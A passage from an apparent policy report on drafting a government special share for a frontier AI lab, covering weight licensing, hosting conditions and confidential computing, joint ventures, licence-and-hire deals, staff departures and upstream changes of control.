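The court held that an agreement's legal effect, not its name, determines whether it is a sale or a licence. An owner sells a patent by transferring the whole patent, a share of it, or the exclusive right to make, use and sell the invention in part of the country. Transferring that exclusive right can be a sale even if it covers only two machines, because it shuts out everyone else, including the original owner.

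Later American courts developed a broader test, under which a licensee counts as the owner if it has received "all substantial rights" in the patent. Judges consider factors such as whether the licensee can exclude others, grant sublicences and decide whether to sue. In *Vaupel v. Meccanica* (1991), the federal appeals court for patents treated a licensee as the owner although the original holder could still veto sublicences and would get the patent back if the licensee went bankrupt.

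US tax law uses the same phrase. Under section 1235 of the tax code, an inventor who transfers all substantial rights to a patent can treat the deal as a sale, even if the buyer pays royalties over many years. The regulations list limits that normally prevent this:

- the licence ends before the patent does;
- it covers only part of the country;
- it leaves out fields of use that have value;
- the inventor can end it at will.

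A special share could borrow this test by requiring consent for any licence that transfers all substantial rights in a model. The veto would then cover a licence that leaves the lab with little more than title, and a lab could not avoid it by calling a sale a licence.

Some of the tax limits would need changing, though. A patent can last 20 years, but a frontier model may be out of date within two. A three-year exclusive licence could so use up the model's whole value but end long before the lab's legal rights did. The drafter could compare the licence's length with the model's useful life, as the Post Office's articles do for assets it sells and leases back. Fields of use are also a poor guide to what the lab has handed over, because a company licensed to use a model only in medicine may have the same weights as one licensed to use it for weapons research.

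### Why the test fails for a copy

Changing those details does not solve the main problem. The "all substantial rights" test depends on what the owner has given up, and a lab that grants a non-exclusive licence gives up very little, because it can keep running the model and license it to anyone else.

This makes sense for patents, because the patent office publishes the invention and a competitor can already read how it works. A non-exclusive licensee mainly gets a promise that the owner will not sue. In *Waterman*, the Supreme Court described a patent right as property "not susceptible of actual delivery or possession".

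Weights are different, because a lab usually keeps them secret and can deliver them. Once a licensee has the file, it can run the model, even if other companies have the file too. If the licence ends, the lab can demand that the licensee delete its copies, but will find it hard to check that the licensee has done so.

The test can even miss the licences that spread a model furthest. An exclusive licence to one foreign company may count as a sale, but if a lab gives ten foreign companies non-exclusive licences and sends each the weights, none of those licences counts, although the model has spread much further. The exclusive licence does a different harm, because the home country may lose the use of the model. A government that worries about both spread and loss of use needs a separate trigger for each.

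### Three licences from the sample lab

A foreign company that owns no shares in the sample lab could license its best model in three ways:

1. For a single payment of $20 billion, it gets exclusive rights to run, modify and sublicense the model for as long as it likes, and to train successors. The lab keeps title and one copy that it may not use.
2. For $2 billion a year over three years, it gets a copy of the weights and a non-exclusive right to run and modify them.
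3. For the same fee, it gets access only through an interface. It sends questions to the lab's computers and receives answers, and the weights never leave.

Limb (1) does not apply to any of these, because no shares change hands. The other tests give different answers.

| Test | Exclusive licence | Non-exclusive, with weights | Interface only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limb (2), based on assets and profits | No consent needed | No consent needed | No consent needed |
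| Limb (2) with Rolls-Royce's price test | Consent needed if a licence can be a disposal | No, the fees are 10% of net assets | No |
| "All substantial rights" | Consent needed | No | No |
| Limb (2A), on sales of protected assets | Probably needed | Doubtful | No |

Under limb (2A), a court that followed the approach in *Waterman* would probably treat the exclusive licence as a sale. The non-exclusive licence is harder to classify, because the government could argue that the lab had sold a copy and the lab could reply that it had only lent one. The veto should not depend on who wins that argument, since the foreign company has the weights either way.

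### A trigger based on delivery

Some rules already treat a licence as a trigger. Royal Mail's articles did so for its trade marks. Under Britain's much broader National Security and Investment Act 2021, a person can gain control of an asset, including information or a technique, by acquiring a right to use it. In July 2022 the government used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company.

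The Act can afford to be broad because companies do not have to notify the government of asset deals, and ministers can call in the few that worry them. Under a special share, the lab has to ask first. If its articles copied the Act's wording, the lab might need consent for every business that subscribed to its chatbot. The trigger therefore needs to be narrower. It could cover delivery of the weights, the right to train on them and exclusivity that shuts out the lab itself:

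> (2B) neither the Company nor any company it controls may, by licence or in any other way:
>
> (a) let anyone outside the group obtain a copy of a protected asset;
>
> (b) give anyone outside the group a right to modify a protected asset, or to use one to train another model; or
>
> (c) give anyone rights that stop the Company from using a protected asset or supplying it to the government.
>
> Each new model delivered under a licence needs consent, and so does any change that extends or widens the licensee's rights.
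>
> Paragraphs (a) and (b) do not apply to a customer that uses a model only through an interface the Company operates, on terms it generally offers, if the Company keeps all the weights and can end the customer's access.

"Protected asset" has the same meaning as in limb (2A). Limb (2B) requires consent for the first two licences but exempts the third if the foreign company uses the lab's general terms.

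The exemption lets ordinary customers adapt a model. Many businesses upload examples of their own work so that a lab can train a customised version for them, and in this arrangement the lab keeps the customised weights. A special right to train a rival model on the model's answers would fall outside the general terms, so it would need consent. Paragraph (a), read literally, also covers a cloud company that stores the weights to run them for the lab, so hosting needs its own conditions.

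Consent for each new model matters because a long licence can cover models that do not exist yet. A government that approved a licence in October 2025 granting rights through 2032 could not have known which models it was approving. But a lab that had promised delivery would break its contract if the government later refused consent, so the licence must make each delivery conditional on that consent.

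Limb (2B) could not easily undo a licence the lab had already granted, because a company's articles do not cancel its contracts with outsiders. If OpenAI adopted the limb now, Microsoft would keep its rights through 2032, and OpenAI could be liable for damages if it withheld a model. The limb would mainly affect later changes. The October 2025 agreement, for example, would have needed consent because it extended Microsoft's rights and added models built after AGI. The end of exclusivity in April 2026 did not widen Microsoft's rights, but OpenAI would have needed consent before delivering the same weights to anyone else.

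The limb applies to domestic licensees as well as foreign ones, because a domestic company could sublicense the weights abroad. The government could give quick consent if a domestic licensee promised not to pass the weights on and to delete them if a foreign company bought the licensee.

This would still cost labs money, because a partner will pay less for rights that a minister might refuse. OpenAI's licence was part of a partnership that brought it billions of dollars from Microsoft. To keep this kind of funding available, a government could approve in advance the right of named partners to run and modify models at named sites, and keep its veto over sublicensing and the training of successors.

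Some customers, such as banks and defence ministries, may also want a model on their own machines for security reasons. Their licences fall outside the exemption even if the customers have no interest in building a rival. The government could approve a standard contract for them, but it would have to accept that some copies of the weights would be on computers the lab does not control.

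## Do hosting deals and joint ventures move a model beyond the veto?

As it stands, limb (2B) would require consent before any cloud company could run the lab's models. A veto that broad could stop the lab from operating. But a blanket exemption would let the lab send the weights almost anywhere by calling the arrangement hosting.

A host might copy the weights or switch off the machines that run them. A foreign state might also use its legal power over the site or its operator. A drafter needs to treat these risks separately, because a lab with well-encrypted weights can still depend on a supplier that can cut it off.

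### Who can read the weights?

A lab can encrypt its weights before storing them in a cloud company's data centre, but that protects them only until someone uses the model. To answer a question, the chips multiply the user's input by the weights. The weights must be decrypted for this step because methods for computing on encrypted numbers are not yet practical at this scale, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains. The AI company Cohere describes its own hosting product in *Security Model*, which warns that without further protection the infrastructure provider "can read anything in host memory".

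The further protection is called confidential computing. In outline, it works like this:

1. The hardware seals off an area of memory that even the machine's operating system cannot read.
2. It measures the software loaded there and signs a statement of the result, called an attestation.
3. The service that holds the decryption key checks the attestation and releases the key only to approved software.
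4. The model runs inside the sealed area, the only place where the weights are readable.

Whoever decides which software may receive the key therefore decides who can read the weights. The host cannot open the file it stores if the lab makes that decision, but a lab that leaves the decision to the host is relying on the host's promise not to read the weights.

Even if the lab holds the keys, the host usually keeps administrative tools that can shut down, copy or reconfigure the service. An unprotected backup elsewhere would also defeat the scheme. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* adds that sealed environments do not have a particularly strong security record, and that a lab using them has to trust the chip maker instead of the cloud company.

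People disagree about how much a lab should trust its hosts. In November 2025 Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that a spying team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, with an executive's backing, could gain access to the machines that hold Claude's weights. Anthropic's security policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams, but not against "sophisticated insiders". One Anthropic employee replied that the company protected its cloud deployments to the same standard as its others, and another said the policy didn't cover Habryka's scenario.

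Much of the argument that followed was about whether a cloud company's staff count as insiders. Habryka guessed that there was only about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. But a special share that left "outside the group" undefined would invite the same argument about cloud staff.

### Who runs the machines?

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers Claude in two main ways. Anthropic operates the model on AWS infrastructure under its *Claude Platform on AWS*, while AWS operates it under Amazon Bedrock. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* says that AWS keeps the models in accounts their makers cannot enter, and Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* confirms that Anthropic staff have no access to the machines. Amazon, a competitor of Anthropic, therefore runs a copy of Claude on machines that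 Anthropic cannot inspect for itself.

According to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, AWS staff cannot sign in to the machines behind Bedrock's newest engine either, and the services that handle weights use attestation. However, the promise is mainly about customers' data, and AWS does not explain there who controls the keys to the weights.

Hosting can also extend beyond the large cloud providers. NVIDIA has published a design for running closed frontier models on customers' own machines with confidential computing. A bank or defence ministry could then keep a copy of a model on its premises without being able to read the weights.

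In the Gulf, the site itself is under another state's law. The partners in Stargate UAE announced in May 2025 that the Abu Dhabi company G42 would build a one-gigawatt computing cluster, and that OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle would operate it. To run a model there, OpenAI must load the model's weights onto the cluster, although it could keep its most capable models in the United States. Having American operators makes it harder for G42's staff to copy the weights, but the Emirati government still has power over the building.

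AWS's European Sovereign Cloud is less of a problem for now. Fröhlich and Söldner report in *AWS Sovereign Cloud* that Amazon plans to add its Nova 2 Lite model and open-weight models from Mistral and OpenAI. Anyone can already download the open-weight models, and Nova 2 Lite is Amazon's own, so these additions would not give Amazon another lab's secret weights.

Since 2018, the US CLOUD Act has let American authorities demand data that an American provider controls, even if the provider stores it abroad. A British lab that kept its weights in a London data centre run by an American company would therefore have to consider US law as well as British law.

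Joint ventures differ even more in what they receive. In February 2025, OpenAI and SoftBank announced an equally owned Japanese company to sell AI services to businesses in Japan. A venture like this needs the model's weights only if it runs the model on its own machines. Other joint ventures own buildings and no AI. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes five American data-centre projects for Anthropic, two of which belong to joint ventures involving Fluidstack, the company that leases the sites and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. A share in either of those ventures brings no right to a model.

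### Can a supplier control a lab it does not own?

Anthropic's commitments to buy and lease computing capacity came to about $895.4 billion in its filing of November 2 (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Amended*, 2026) and $900.9 billion eight days later (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). About $213.8 billion of the earlier figure depended on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance, or was under contracts that could still be ended. Most of the rest is presumably firm. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* describes an earlier draft of the filing in which most of the spending was under non-cancellable contracts. A lab with such contracts cannot easily leave a supplier if its government comes to distrust that supplier.

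Short contracts create the opposite problem. Anthropic agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Either side can end the supply on 90 days' notice once initial periods expire in January and March 2027. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, also founded the rival lab xAI. In the third quarter, short-term computing made up $5.0 billion of Anthropic's $9.9 billion computing and infrastructure expense. Anthropic does not name the supplier, but SpaceX received about the same amount from its largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic.

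A supplier that can withdraw so much capacity may not need a board seat to influence a lab. Forlini reports that Anthropic's prospectus also warns about Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are its suppliers, investors, customers and competitors. They might put their own computing needs first, or use what they learn about Anthropic's needs to compete with it. Such influence doesn't count towards the 15% cap in limb (1).

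The special share cannot stop a supplier from giving notice, because the articles bind the lab and not its suppliers. The government could influence the contract only before the lab signed it, for example by demanding a year's notice. But that would rule out short-term deals like the one with SpaceX, and a lab that needs computers urgently has little power to insist on better terms. A more realistic rule would make the lab report any supplier that provides more than, say, a quarter of its capacity, and explain how it would replace that supplier. Anthropic has spent years building software that spreads its work across chips from four makers, partly to reduce its dependence on any one supplier.

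### What can a lender take after a default?

Anthropic will use many machines that it does not own. According to Epoch AI, investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to a separate company, which buys racks of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The racks are the lenders' collateral. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps supply the chips and guarantees most of the debt, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Google can take over Fluidstack's lease at one of the data centres if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

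If the sample lab defaulted under such a deal, it could lose a large part of its computing power without any decision by its board. Limb (2) would not apply, because the lab never owned the racks and so would not be disposing of them. The debt is not on the lab's books either, as Cape Fear Advisors point out in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*.

A default on this lease would not give Broadcom any right to the weights, though copies might still be on the racks' disks. A loan secured on intellectual property is more dangerous, because the weights could be the collateral. In the United States, a secured lender can generally sell or license the collateral after a default without going to court. A loan secured on "all assets" may well cover the weights even if the loan agreement doesn't mention them.

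The government therefore needs its veto when the lab grants the security, because the lab has no decision left to make by the time it defaults. Limb (2A) requires consent to pledge the weights, but it may not cover security over shares in a subsidiary that holds them, in which case a lender could take the shares and get the model along with the subsidiary.

### The 50/50 joint venture

Suppose the sample lab and a foreign telecoms company each own half of a new company abroad. The telecoms company provides the data centre and the lab provides its best model. The telecoms company gets no shares in the lab.

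Consent is not required under limb (1), because no votes in the lab change hands, or under limb (2), because the lab's accounts record the weights at zero. Limb (2) also does not cover what the venture does later, because the lab cannot outvote its partner and so probably does not control the venture.

The added limbs do better, but their answers depend on what the venture receives:

| What the lab provides | Consent under limbs (1) and (2)? | Under limb (2A)? | Under limb (2B)? |
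|---|---|---|---|
| Readable weights, which the venture will own | No | Yes | Yes |
| Readable weights under a licence | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Encrypted weights that only the lab can unlock | No | No | Doubtful |
| Access through the lab's interface, on its general terms | No | No | No |

The lab could try to avoid limb (2B) by taking 51% of the venture, which would then count as part of the "group" as Rolls-Royce's articles define it. But the telecoms company's engineers could still work beside the machines, so for this limb the group should include only the lab and its wholly owned subsidiaries.

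A venture's ownership can also change after delivery. Equal partners often agree that if they deadlock, one may name a price at which the other must either sell its half or buy the first partner's half. If the lab could not afford to buy, it would have to sell, and a wholly foreign company would hold the weights. The lab's articles do not bind the venture, so the government would have to set conditions before it consented. It could require the joint-venture agreement to give the lab a veto over copying, moving or sublicensing the model, and to bar the lab from waiving that veto without the government's approval. The agreement should also require the venture to delete the weights before any buyout.

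### Conditions for hosting

A further limb could allow ordinary hosting without a separate consent for each contract:

> (2C) neither the Company nor any company it controls may:
>
> (a) grant security over a protected asset, or over shares in a company that holds one; or
>
> (b) let anyone outside the group store or run a protected asset for it, unless the arrangement meets the hosting conditions.
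>
> The hosting conditions are that:
>
> (i) only the Company can authorise release of the decryption keys, and the host cannot read the asset even while running it;
>
> (ii) every copy stays at a site, and with an operator, that the Special Shareholder has approved;
>
> (iii) no supplier, lender or partner may take over the running of the asset, and anyone who takes over the machines must receive them erased; and
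>
> (iv) the Company notifies the Special Shareholder before delivery.
>
> A host that meets these conditions does not "obtain a copy" under limb (2B). In both limbs, "group" means the Company and its wholly owned subsidiaries.

Condition (iii) limits step-in rights, which let a supplier or lender take over when a company fails to perform. Banning them altogether would be expensive. In Anthropic's chip financing, the largest portion of the debt, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest with Broadcom's support, while a smaller portion without that support pays 8.5%. Epoch AI notes that part of the gap reflects who gets paid first, so the support is worth at most 2.75 percentage points, or about $660 million a year on the $24 billion. Condition (iii) would still let Broadcom take the racks but not the model.

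The ban on security over weights would probably not have prevented that deal either, because the lenders relied on the racks, the lease payments and Broadcom. The ban might make borrowing much harder for a struggling lab with few other assets.

Condition (i) is the hardest to meet. Some AI chips have no built-in confidential computing, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss running a finished model but not training one. For training, the government might have to accept readable weights at approved sites where the lab's own staff run the machines.

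Bedrock might also fail condition (i), because AWS operates the model there. Yet Anthropic directs customers that need certain US government and defence security approvals to Bedrock, so a strict American clause could cut off government agencies. A standing consent for named services would avoid this, provided the government had checked who controls the keys.

Approving sites and operators in advance mainly saves time. Anthropic signed its series of deals with SpaceX between May and October 2026, and could have lost the capacity if a review had taken months. For a new site, the articles could give the government ten business days to object and treat silence as approval. Treating silence as approval is safer for hosting than for a sale of weights, because the lab keeps the keys. If the government objected later, the lab could refuse to release the keys again, and the host could not use the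 file it held unless someone had already broken the protection.

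## What can a veto do when the staff leave?

Limbs (2A), (2B) and (2C) protect files, but a lab can keep every file and still lose the people who know how to build the next model. A rival gains more by hiring them when more of their skill isn't recorded in the files.

### Skill that documents do not carry

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, is the classic study of this question. It distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". People mostly learn it by working alongside someone who has it.

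The physicists of the Manhattan Project expected the hard part to be making plutonium and enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy, as MacKenzie and Spinardi recounted in The Independent. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

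The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. Both countries still took longer to test a bomb than Los Alamos had. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they also had to build reactors to make the plutonium.

The argument is weaker for AI. A bomb design is useless without skilled machinists, but anyone with suitable chips can run a finished model. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading labs, and an AI agent that runs an experiment usually leaves a log of what it tried. Some of what engineers once learned only by experience is therefore now in files that limb (2A) can protect. But people still choose which experiments are worth running and notice when a result looks wrong, and they rarely write down how they do it.

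In March 2024, Microsoft hired almost the whole team of Inflection, a start-up that had built its own large models and a chatbot called Pi. Inflection kept Pi and all its intellectual property, but it still needed an agreement under which some of the employees who had left for Microsoft would help their replacements, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). Owning the code was not enough to keep the business running smoothly. With today's coding agents, the new staff might have needed less help.

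### The licence-and-hire deals

The Inflection deal was an early example of licence-and-hire, in which a buyer licenses a company's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company. The table shows the best-known deals, including one in which the buyer took a large stake instead of relying on a licence.

| Deal | Payment | Who moved | What the buyer got | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
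| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | Two founders and almost all the staff | Non-exclusive licence | Pi, and a plan to sell models to businesses |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Two founders and about 30 of 130 staff | Non-exclusive licence | A chatbot company that relied more on other companies' models |
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | About $15 billion | The chief executive and a few colleagues | 49% stake without votes | A data supplier under a new chief executive |
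| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | Two founders and some research staff | Non-exclusive licence | A coding start-up that a rival, Cognition, agreed to buy within days |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $17 billion | The founder, the president and most of the staff | Non-exclusive licence | A company valued at $3.5 billion in August 2026 |
| Nvidia and Poolside, August 2026 | $6 billion, plus a $1 billion investment | Job offers to 109 staff; the three founders stay | Non-exclusive licence and a stake of about 8% | A company valued at $12 billion before the investment |

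Microsoft paid Inflection $620 million for the licence and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring, according to American Action Forum's *FTC eyes reverse acquihires in AI sector*, and Inflection used the money to pay off its investors. Amazon made a similar deal with the start-up Adept three months later, hiring the founders and about 66% of the employees.

Poolside builds AI models for programming. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*, describes a letter to Poolside's investors, which states that the deal is "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire" (a purchase made to obtain staff). Nvidia licensed the software Poolside uses to build models, which may be worth more to a rival than any one model. In the same month, SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reported another such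 deal. By October, Nvidia was in early talks with Reflection AI, in which it already had a stake. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*, notes that taking the staff and technology could spare Nvidia a lengthy review.

Press reports originally put the Groq deal at $20 billion, but Nvidia's annual report gives $17 billion, according to TheEnergyMag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Nvidia recorded only $2.5 billion of this as developed technology and $14.4 billion, about 85%, as goodwill, the part of a price that a buyer cannot assign to identifiable assets. Under American accounting rules, goodwill includes the value of an acquired team, and a buyer can record it only when it has acquired a business. Nvidia therefore seems to have accounted for the deal as the purchase of a business and not just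 a licence. 杨, in *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权，另投10亿美元并吸纳百余名员工*, reports that the great majority of Groq's staff moved.

The sample clause would miss all six deals, even if every buyer were foreign. Five of the buyers got no shares or a stake well below the 15% cap in limb (1). Meta's 49% of Scale AI carried no votes, so it would count as 0%. Limb (2) would not apply either, because the sellers kept their technology and the limb does not clearly treat hiring or licensing as a disposal.

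### How merger authorities classified the hiring

British merger law applies when two "enterprises" come under common control. An enterprise is all or part of the activities of a business, and need not be a company. The CMA therefore had to decide whether Microsoft had acquired part of Inflection's business or had only recruited people.

Microsoft argued that each employee had decided individually to resign, and that no job offer depended on how many others accepted. It said it took the licence only so that its new staff could use what they knew without being sued. Inflection still owned its products and could license its technology to anyone.

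The CMA looked at the substance of the deal. Microsoft had gained a team with shared know-how, existing projects and established ways of working, which it could not have put together by hiring people one at a time. The CMA concluded that the core team and its know-how would have been an enterprise even without the licence. It cleared the deal because Inflection had been too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

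Until Microsoft hired staff from Inflection, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had doubted that it could review such hiring, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Microsoft Inflection direct hiring as a new challenge for merger control* (2025). In *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), the authority called the deal a de facto takeover, though it relied on the licence and financing terms as well as the staff. It could not review the deal because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few German users. The European Commission also considered the agreements a merger but took no decision, as TipRanks' *EU won’t scrutinize Microsoft’s acquihire of Inflection under EU merger rules* reports.

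If a special share copied the British test and required consent whenever a lab transferred an "enterprise", the lab's directors would find it hard to apply. They would have to decide before signing whether the deal met the test, while the CMA decided more than five months after the deal, with the help of board papers and internal documents from both companies. The British test is also meant to protect competition, and a team can be a weak competitor and still have know-how that a government wants to keep.

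### What the American agencies have done

In the United States, companies must notify the antitrust agencies of mergers above a certain size ($133.9 million in 2026). Companies often assume that a licence combined with hiring falls outside this duty, so the agencies may learn of a deal only after it closes.

In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was beginning to examine whether such deals were attempts to get around merger review. No regulator had unwound one by then, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026) reports that another commissioner, Mark Meador, said the FTC could investigate the hiring of a whole team even without a merger filing. By June, Ferguson had told MLex (2026) that the agency had become better at spotting these deals before they closed and was studying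 whether its existing powers were enough.

The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured the Groq deal to avoid review. It opened the inquiry soon after the announcement and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). The department could seek fines, but Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, considers the case difficult. Antitrust review generally depends on whether control of a company has changed, and a non-exclusive licence does not transfer control.

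In a March letter to Nvidia, Senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) argued that although Groq can still license its chip designs to others, the licence is worth much less to them once the people who would have improved the designs work for Nvidia. The same reasoning applies to an AI lab, whose models become outdated even faster than chips.

### Why a veto cannot keep people at work

The veto covers acts of the company, so it does not apply when an employee resigns. British and American courts do not order people to keep working for an employer they want to leave.

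Contracts can delay some departures. A non-compete term bars a former employee from working for a rival for a set period, but California, where most of the American frontier labs are based, voids nearly all such terms. The main exception is for owners who sell their business, so a buyer that acquires a whole company can hold its founders to a non-compete. English courts enforce these terms if they are reasonable. Google DeepMind has reportedly held some British researchers to them for up to a year, which is a useful delay in a field that moves this fast.

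The FTC has abandoned its attempt to ban non-competes nationally but still challenges individual agreements, according to Proskauer's *FTC focus antitrust spotlight on acqui-hires, noncompetes*. The agency has also acted against agreements not to hire another company's staff, so rival labs cannot safely prevent departures by promising not to recruit from each other.

Trade-secret law protects valuable information that a company has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A researcher who copies the training records on their last day at work has probably broken it, but one who has better judgement about training runs after five years at the lab has not, because general skill belongs to the employee. The lab might have a claim against a researcher who remembers that a particular method failed and steers a new employer away from it, but would struggle to prove it. American federal law also does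 not let a court block someone from taking a job merely because of what they know.

A government could use its veto to press a lab for stricter employment contracts, with long notice periods and non-competes where the law allows them. But the best researchers have plenty of other offers and might not join on those terms.

### Acts that need the lab's agreement

If the buyer could simply hire the team, it is hard to see why Microsoft would have paid $650 million to a company it was leaving almost empty. Part of the answer is that the lab had things to sell that its employees could not offer. These are the acts that a veto can cover:

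- releasing staff from notice periods, duties of confidence or promises not to recruit colleagues;
- promising not to sue over the hiring, or over the use of what the staff know;
- licensing the technology the staff have been working on;
- accepting money that depends on the hiring;
- helping the new employer, or getting help from it, during the handover.

According to the CMA, Microsoft's job offers in the Inflection deal were conditional on an agreement in which Inflection and its shareholders waived their claims. A minister with a veto over Inflection's waiver could have stopped the deal in that form, although the shareholders could still have waived their own claims.

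Limb (2B) already covers most such licences, but it may not cover a bare promise not to sue, under which nothing is handed over. The buyer may need only that promise if the staff remember enough to rebuild the code.

The veto could also leave the lab worse off. Suppose a foreign company offers the sample lab $5 billion for a licence and a release, and plans to hire 150 of the lab's 200 researchers. If the minister refuses consent, the company can still make the job offers. If most of the researchers accept, the lab loses them and the $5 billion that would have repaid its investors.

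The risk of lawsuits would deter some buyers, but perhaps not one with billions to spend. In 2025 Meta hired several OpenAI researchers individually, without a licence from OpenAI. The veto is therefore most useful before anyone has resigned, while the buyer still wants a deal that removes the risk of lawsuits. The government could then agree to the release in return for terms such as a narrower licence, staggered departures or a promise to keep the work in the country.

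### Would a one-fifth trigger work?

The clause could also give the government its rights when staff leave, for example if a fifth of a lab's named research staff join one employer within a year. This trigger would be easy to apply because the lab knows who has left and can usually find out where they went.

The trigger would have applied to Inflection, Adept and probably Groq. At Character.AI, about 23% of all staff moved, and probably a higher share of its researchers. The trigger would not have applied to Scale AI, where Meta mainly wanted the chief executive. Whether it would apply to Poolside depends on how many of the 109 people were researchers.

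A list of the lab's ten stars would produce frequent false alarms from ordinary turnover, while a list of 50 or more would produce very few. If each researcher independently has a 5% chance of joining a particular rival in a given year, the chance that a list of 10 loses at least two people to that rival, enough to trigger an alarm, is about 9%. With four such rivals, the chance of an alarm from at least one of them is roughly 30% a year. On a list of 50, an alarm takes ten departures to the same rival, and the yearly chance of that is well below 0.1% for each rival.

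In practice, researchers follow colleagues they trust, so their decisions to leave are not independent. Most of the remaining false alarms would come from group moves. The table gives examples for the sample lab, which has 200 researchers on its list and a threshold of 40.

| What happens within a year | Share of the list | Trigger met? | Is that the right result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign rival hires 150 researchers and takes a licence | 75% | Yes | Yes |
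| Thirty researchers leave for seven different employers | Under 15% for any one | No | Yes |
| The lab closes its robotics group and one company hires 45 of the researchers | 22.5% | Yes | No, if the lab no longer needs their work |
| Forty-four researchers leave to found a new lab at home | 22% | Yes | Doubtful |
| A foreign rival hires the 12 people who run the largest training runs | 6% | No | No |

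Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so a new lab started by departing staff is a realistic case. A government might welcome a second frontier lab in its own country, but under this trigger the old lab could ask the government to treat the new one as a threat.

The 12 training specialists are a bigger problem. Lowering the threshold to 5% would catch them, but 5% of a list of 200 is only ten people, the number expected to join each rival in a normal year under the earlier assumption. And because the articles of a British company are public, a careful buyer could hire just 39 people to stay below the current threshold.

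The trigger also comes late, as 40 people have already gone by the time it is met. It seems better to apply the veto to the lab's own agreements from a much lower number, and to use the one-fifth test only as a backstop:

> (2D) if one employer hires, or offers to hire, five or more of the Company's research staff within 12 months, neither the Company nor any company it controls may, in connection with the hiring:
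>
> (a) release anyone from a notice period, a duty of confidence or a restriction on competing or recruiting;
>
> (b) promise not to bring claims over the hiring, or over the use of what the staff know; or
>
> (c) license technology to that employer, exchange technical help with it, or accept money from it.
>
> If a fifth of the research staff join one employer within 12 months, any new contract between the Company and that employer made in the next 12 months needs consent, unless it is on general terms or is for the supply of computing power to the Company.
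>
> "Research staff" means the people on the Company's register of those who design, train or secure its models. Employers under common control count as one. Nothing in this limb restricts anyone's freedom to resign or to work elsewhere.

The minimum of five lets the lab settle ordinary departures without asking a minister. The one-fifth test is meant to catch a buyer that hires staff first and asks for the licence six months later, when the lab might say the two are unconnected. The test does not block the hiring, so if it is triggered wrongly, the lab's contract is delayed but its staff can still leave.

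The exception for computing power exists because a lab's main suppliers are also its rivals. If Google hired a fifth of Anthropic's researchers, a ban on new contracts without this exception could cut Anthropic off from Google's chips just when it was short of staff. Any hosting under a contract the exception allows would still have to meet the conditions in limb (2C).

The register is sensitive because it would be useful to recruiters and foreign intelligence services. The lab could keep it and give the government only the totals, which an auditor would check.

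Limb (2D) covers both domestic and foreign employers. The buyer in all six deals was American, as were most of the sellers, so an American clause limited to foreign employers would have missed nearly all of them. As with domestic licensees, the government could consent quickly once it had checked who owns the employer. A foreign company can open an office near the lab and hire its researchers without their having to move.

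## What if control changes higher up the ownership chain?

Suppose a foreign buyer takes over the parent company that owns all the shares in the sample lab. This is an upstream change of control. The lab's register still lists the parent as its only shareholder. The lab has not sold or licensed anything or lost any staff, so the limbs on assets and hiring do not apply. Limb (1) limits the votes a foreign person may "hold", but the parent can argue that it still holds them all.

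Rolls-Royce's wording is better here because it also counts votes that an investor holds through a company it controls. But if the parent owned the whole lab, the usual remedy, a forced sale down to 15%, would break up the group.

### Which company should issue the share?

The golden share in the steel deal is in U.S. Steel, not Nippon Steel, so, as Weil points out, the American government's influence extends only to the American business. The published list of acts the government can veto does not include a change in control of Nippon Steel. The unpublished national security agreement might fill that gap, for example with a duty to report a change of owner, but the company's summary of the government's rights includes no such provision.

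The gap matters less for steel than it would for AI. The golden share is perpetual, so a new owner of Nippon Steel would still need consent to close a mill or move the headquarters. If the new owner were foreign, CFIUS could probably review the purchase too, because the buyer would gain control of an American business. A steelworks also stays much the same under a new owner, whereas a new owner of an AI lab could ask to see the model weights.

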